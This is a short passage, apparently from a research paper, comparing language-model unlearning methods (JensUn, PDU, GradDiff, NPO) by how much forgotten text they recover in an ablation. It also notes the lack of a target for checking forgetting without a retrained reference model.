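With the forgetting hinge inactive, only the starting method's own loss suppresses the text to be forgotten. Recovered text was lowest for JensUn (0.026), PDU (0.030) and GradDiff (0.036), whose losses Yin and colleagues describe as still suppressing most strongly at that stage. It was 0.28 for NPO, whose suppression had mostly faded. This version is therefore closer to extra training with the old loss and a stronger retain term than to calibration. It also has no target for the forgotten text, and a developer without a retrained model for comparison can't check whether the margins ended near those of a model that never saw the text or far below them.
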